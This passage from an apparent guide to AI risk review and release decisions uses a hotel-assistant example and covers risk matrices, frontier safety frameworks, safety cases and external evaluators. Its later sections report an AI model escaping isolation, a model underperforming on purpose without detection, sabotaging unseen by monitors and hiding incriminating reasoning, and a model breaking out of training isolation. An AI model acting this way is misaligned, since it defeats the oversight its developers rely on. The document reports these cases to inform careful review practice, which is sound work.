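A fully ticked checklist may only mean that someone wanted to finish the form. The hotel group's auditor can check for this by repeating a few of the tests. If four of the 15 results are wrong and the auditor repeats three tests at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong result is 64%, but it falls to 20% if only one is wrong. The auditor should therefore always repeat the tests for items that can block the whole release, and choose among the rest at random. The hotel group could also occasionally include an outdated test log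 to see whether the auditor notices.

Lists also tend to grow, since adding an item is an easy response to any incident. If the hotel group adds one a month, it will have 75 items in five years. At 20 minutes each, a review would then take 25 hours instead of five, and people would start to skim. Even careful selection doesn't always keep a list short. The Coalition for Health AI mostly kept considerations that at least half of its survey respondents rated extremely important, and still ended up with 56 criteria at one checkpoint, compared with 19 items across all three pauses in the surgical list.

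The hotel group can move any check that a program can do, such as the $200 limit, into automatic tests that run with every change. The checklist then needs only one item for those checks, confirming that the tests passed. The group shouldn't delete an item just because the result is always "met", just as surgical teams still need to count sponges even though they rarely leave one in a patient.

As with impact assessments, the people who know most about a system usually also want to release it. Leape points out in the PSNet interview that a pilot goes down with the plane, while patients bear almost all the consequences of medical mistakes. An AI provider's position is similar to a surgeon's, because the guest, not the provider, is in danger if the assistant reveals where she is staying. The hotel group's auditor should therefore report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

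A language model can now draft convincing answers to all 15 items in a minute. This is a particular problem for items that need only a description, such as "explain how you considered misuse", because the model can write a thoughtful paragraph about an assessment that never took place. Reviewers can therefore no longer take a detailed answer as a sign of effort.

Items that require a test log, a timed rehearsal or a database comparison are harder to answer falsely by accident. The reviewer should open the original record rather than a summary, and a simple program can check that the version number in the log matches the release. Language models can still help by comparing each answer with its evidence and pointing out contradictions. Before the hotel group uses a model to draft answers, it can remove the red-team report from the files and ask for the answers again. If the model's answers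 still state that the assistant protects guests' bookings, the group shouldn't use the model to fill in the form.

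## Rating the risk and deciding on release

The hotel group's assistant failed seven of the 15 items on its checklist. The blocking rules determine what happens after those failures, but someone still has to decide whether to accept the risks that no item covers. Reviewers usually start by rating each risk.

### From a finding to a rating

A rating should reflect how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, whether anyone can undo it, and how many people it would affect. For two of the assistant's risks, the hotel group might write:

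| | Refunds for invented complaints | A former partner finds and attacks a guest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Up to $200 per booking | Injury or death |
| Likelihood | About 100 a month | Unknown, probably rare |
| Reversibility | The hotel can absorb or recover the money | None |
| Number affected | The hotel group | One guest at a time |

Many organisations combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix:

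| | Minor | Serious | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Frequent** | Medium | High | High |
| **Occasional** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Rare** | Low | Low | Medium |

Here, "rare" means less than once a year, "occasional" means 1 to 12 times a year, and "frequent" means more than 12 times a year. A minor harm costs up to $200. A serious harm costs between $200 and $20,000 or exposes private information, and a severe harm injures or kills someone.

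Invented complaints are frequent but minor, while an attack on a guest is rare but severe, so the risk matrix rates both as medium. A manager who saw only the ratings would treat them alike. The matrix also leaves out reversibility and the number of people affected. The hotel group could raise the rating by one level for any irreversible harm, which would make the attack a high risk.

The rating for the attack depends on how often a disclosure leads to one, which the hotel group can only guess. Suppose ten people a year try to trace someone through the assistant, each tries five wordings, and each wording has a 15% chance of working, as in the attacks after the first repair. About 56% of these people would succeed, resulting in 5.6 disclosures a year. If one disclosure in ten leads to an attack, there is an attack about every two years, which counts as rare. If one in five does, there is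 slightly more than one a year, which counts as occasional and raises the rating to high.

### Cox's objections to risk matrices

In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of risk matrices and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks can get the same rating.

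A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the assistant wrongly promises a free airport transfer 13 times a year, costing $210 each time. This is frequent and serious, so the hotel's matrix rates it high, although it costs only $2,730 a year. Suppose it also cancels a block of conference rooms nine times in ten years, costing $19,000 each time. This is rare and serious, so the matrix rates it low, although it costs on average $17,100 a year. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of Cox's in which an older version of the US military's safety standard ranks hazards from fuel leaks in the wrong order.

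Cox therefore set a minimum requirement called weak consistency, under which every risk in the highest category should be larger than every risk in the lowest (explained on the blog Eight to Late, 2009). The hotel's matrix fails this test. Narrower bands would help, but the middle categories could still contain errors.

The errors are worst when severe harms are rare and frequent harms are minor, which is common. In that situation, as Eight to Late notes, a matrix can do worse than a random ranking. To see why, score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, call anything above 0.5 "high", and suppose the two scores always add up to 0.75:

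| Likelihood | Severity | Product | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.60 (high) | 0.15 (low) | 0.09 | Medium |

If one score is above 0.5, the other is below 0.25, so the product is below 0.125. If both scores are between 0.25 and 0.5, the product is above 0.125. The matrix therefore gives the higher rating to the smaller risk whenever it rates two risks differently, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

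Cox recommended using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgments behind them. A matrix takes little effort to fill in, and doing so can reveal that two managers have different accidents in mind, but it is a poor way to decide which of two risks to deal with first.

### Decisions without a known likelihood

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* recommends using attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes to an attacker's goal, to replace the categories with numbers. This works if someone can estimate the probability of each step. The hotel group has records on which to base its estimates for refund fraud, but almost none for stalking.

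A team can still work out how likely the harm would have to be to change the decision. The database repair will take a week. Suppose the delay costs the hotel group $12,000 and the group values preventing an attack at $5 million or more. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of an attack during that week is above 12,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or about one in 400. The lower of the two guesses above puts the chance at about one in 90, so the hotel group should wait even if that guess is four times too high.

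Reviewers can also spend less time estimating likelihood and more time checking safeguards. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, recommends mapping the possible accidents, identifying the controls that matter most, and checking that they are adequate and reliable. For the hotel, this means thoroughly testing the login and the database restriction instead of debating how many guests have dangerous former partners.

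### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It has four functions, which Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues describe in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2023):

| Function | What it covers | At the hotel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Map | Identifying risks in context | Someone notices that a former partner may know a guest's password |
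| Measure | Rating how trustworthy the system is | Testers count disclosures in new attacks |
| Manage | Deciding which risks to prioritise, avoid, reduce or accept | The assistant gets no access to bookings until the repair |
| Govern | Setting policies, roles and responsibilities | The operations director has the authority to delay the launch |

The framework doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, so two hotel groups could carry out all four functions and reach opposite decisions about the same assistant. Barrett and colleagues expect that insurers or courts may still look for reasonable use of the framework as a sign of due care. For risks that nobody can yet measure, they suggest documenting the steps taken to find and reduce them so that an outsider can check those steps.

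### Capability thresholds

The likelihood of misuse is especially hard to estimate for the most capable models, often called frontier models. Nobody has useful statistics, for example, on AI-assisted attacks that disable a country's power grid. Many frontier developers therefore use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do and not on how likely someone is to use it for harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found such thresholds in nine companies' safety policies in 2025, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*).

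OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it needs safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
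- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is the "critical capability level". In the September 2025 version of its framework, these levels cover misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, as well as AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control. Anthropic's policy linked sets of safeguards to "AI Safety Levels". In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The company has since begun publishing risk reports, in which it explains how large it thinks particular risks are, and why.

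A threshold is easier to test than a likelihood, and a company can commit to one before it has a product to sell. If a system crosses the threshold, the company can still release it but needs stronger safeguards, and usually the company itself judges whether they are strong enough.

### The EU code for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models. The EU presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

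Under the code's safety and security chapter, a provider writes a framework that states in advance which risks it will accept. It assesses at least four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. In most cases the evidence must include evaluations by independent outsiders. The provider must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

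OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet these duties and those of a similar California law. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its May announcement of the document that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

These duties fall on the developer of the model inside the hotel assistant, so the hotel group still has to review its own bookings and payment tool.

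### Safety cases

In a safety case, someone sets out a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The hotel group could write one for the claim that no stranger can use the assistant to learn where a guest is staying:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
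| The database returns only the logged-in guest's bookings | Tests of the code, and attacks in English and Spanish | A second connection, such as one to the loyalty programme |
| The person who has logged in is the guest | A code sent to her phone | A former partner who can read her messages |
| The assistant can't learn her hotel another way | A search of everything else it can read | Her name in another guest's stored complaint |

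The second row has a weakness that better code can't remove. A checklist could show a tick beside an item about login, but the safety case makes clear that the operations director is accepting a residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

Readers can overlook missing evidence when an argument is well written, so an outside reviewer helps. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes to the report.

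In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

### OpenAI's review at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A summary by a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), gives the main protections at each:

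| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public uses it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Alignment here means training the model to behave as its developers intend. A classifier is a program that detects dangerous requests or actions. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review examines the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

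The review before internal deployment is the most important difference from an ordinary product launch. Once deployed internally, the model can reach the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code, so it can do harm before any customer has used it. OpenAI first tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and reruns recorded coding tasks to see how it behaves. In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing evaluations had missed, then built new tests from those failures before restoring limited access (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

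Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about outside testers, who until recently often received only the final version, shortly before release. Testers brought in that late could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during an internal evaluation much earlier in development.

### The delayed release of GPT-6 Astra

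On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards and had told the White House about the delay. Less than two weeks later, work on Astra was still paused until it could move to a more secure environment, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, according to Maundrill's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026).

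OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, OpenAI also had Astra attack a well-protected browser. Astra escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer underneath. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

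OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. It withheld the most advanced cybersecurity functions from the public, gave them to a small group of testers, and planned to give them to vetted defenders next. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might block legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The evidence at release was mixed. In tests with jailbreaks (messages written to get around a model's rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI planted tempting targets near a hard task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

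OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors.

These results are consistent, since Astra evaded the monitors when testers pushed it to. But a test in which a model appears to do nothing wrong is weaker evidence if the model can hide what it is doing. The restriction on cyber functions seems a reasonable response to misuse, but it does little about the risk that Astra hides its actions. For that, OpenAI relied on better alignment and on monitors that it knew Astra could sometimes evade.

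### How the decision differs from a software release gate

A conventional software team often has a release gate, a set of conditions that a new version must meet, such as passing every required test and having no serious known defects. A program can check most of these conditions. If a refund calculator returns $180 instead of $90, the release stops, and nobody needs to debate whether the result is wrong.

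There is no natural pass mark for Astra's 91.5%. The remaining 8.5% of requests got past one layer of protection, and whether that is acceptable depends on how good the other layers are. Reviewers may also disagree about which criterion to use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score was equally accurate across groups. Both sides used the same data but defined fairness differently.

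An AI review also has more possible outcomes than pass or fail. The hotel group can make a separate decision for each function:

| Decision | When it fits | At the hotel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | The harm is severe or the function isn't worth the risk | The assistant never gets the power to move other guests |
| Restrict | One function or group of users causes most of the risk | It answers questions about parking and breakfast, without access to bookings |
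| Stage | A small trial would reveal the remaining faults, and staff can undo them | After the repair, it issues refunds at one hotel |
| Release | The residual risk is acceptable | It issues refunds at every hotel |

Even the restricted version has to wait for the repeated tests.

A staged release reveals common faults but provides little evidence about rare ones. If the first hotel has 1,000 conversations in a month and no disclosures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or 150 disclosures among 50,000 conversations. The decision to give the assistant access to bookings therefore has to be based on the database restriction and the attacks against it. The trial is better for checking whether refunds arrive and the front desk can handle the extra questions.

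### Who reviews

OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, separate from its product teams, that recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The group therefore can't stop a release by itself. This arrangement is common in companies, and it is one reason many people want outside reviewers too.

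Outsiders usually have less access. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish internal teams, who can examine the model and its training, from trusted third parties with partial access and from independent researchers who can only send messages and read the replies. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some outsiders work inside the company:

| Assessor | Company | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
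| METR | Anthropic | Six people with access similar to an employee's |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert control |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR and Goodfire | OpenAI | Separate assessments, each with an agreed scope |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what the company looks for in an evaluator, including expertise and signs of independence such as not owning Anthropic shares. METR's staff have Anthropic equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require some redactions.

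In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic's redactions had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know more than they would from Anthropic alone, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

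OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

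Apollo had negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls essential. It soon used that right. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

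Assessors depend on the company's goodwill for full access, and those who stay independent may see only the finished product. Any assessor should at least have the right to say which information the company withheld, since this reveals no trade secrets. The hotel group could put the same condition in its contract with an outside tester.

Both companies have also made commitments to the US government. Anthropic explains that companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible.

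### Proposals for audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors get more access to confidential information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

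To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also propose a body that audits the auditors, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. But if the company pays for the audit, its auditor still has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a review process for ordinary organisations. The reviewer interviews everyone from managers to affected communities, compares the work with a list of good practices, and recommends improvements. The researchers tried the process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, then interviewed six experts about the process. The trials revealed problems specific to each system,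 but two trials can't show whether the process prevents harm.

### Speed and depth

A company that releases hundreds of changes a year can't give each one two days of red teaming. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of risks to privacy and society. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said that people would still review new and complex issues.

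Automating the simple cases can free experts for the hard ones, but hard cases may be mistaken for simple ones. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year, of which 20 need a careful review, and its questionnaire identifies 16 of them. If experts also check a random tenth of the changes that passed the questionnaire, they will find on average 0.4 of the four missed changes a year, or one every two and a half years. It would be better to send certain changes to a person whatever the questionnaire's result, such as any that give the system new data or the power to spend money.

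Vadlamani and colleagues argue that competing companies have reasons to put quick deployment ahead of careful evaluation. A rule that a company sets before it knows the launch date, like the hotel's rule about disclosures, is harder to bend than a judgment made the night before launch.

### Conditions after release

The decision to release should include instructions for what happens afterwards, starting with monitoring. If staff at the hotel group read 200 random conversations a week, they have an 87% chance each week of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 1% of conversations. They would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one in 5,000, so the hotel also needs alarms for specific faults, such as the one on invented bookings.

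Monitoring helps only if someone can act on an alarm. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got past its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

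The hotel group has rehearsed switching the assistant off. It should also rehearse a rollback to the previous version, because that version may not work with the new database code.

Incidents that hurt nobody still need a report, because they show where a safeguard failed. OpenAI's policy is to investigate every failure of its safeguards, harmful or not, and any employee can propose making a failure public. Under the EU code, the deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The hotel group and its provider should agree on their own deadlines, including one for telling a guest that someone else has seen their booking.

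Finally, the approval should expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them no longer holds. OpenAI has to update its governance framework if a model's capabilities change materially or a new connection raises the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, and it reviews the framework at least once a year. For the hotel assistant, the triggers might be:

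| Change | What the hotel group repeats |
| --- | --- |
| A new model, or new written instructions | The attacks, the refund tests and the comparison of refusals |
| A new tool or source of data | The threat profiles, the control diagrams and the impact assessment |
| A new language or group of users | The attacks and ordinary conversations with speakers or members of that group |
| A tenfold rise in use | The estimates of rare failures and of extra work for staff |
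| A disclosure, or an alarm nobody can explain | The whole review of access to bookings, with that access switched off |
| One year without any of these | The full review |

The hotel group can't watch for all of these changes by itself, so the contract should require the provider to announce every model update and keep the old version available until the tests are complete.
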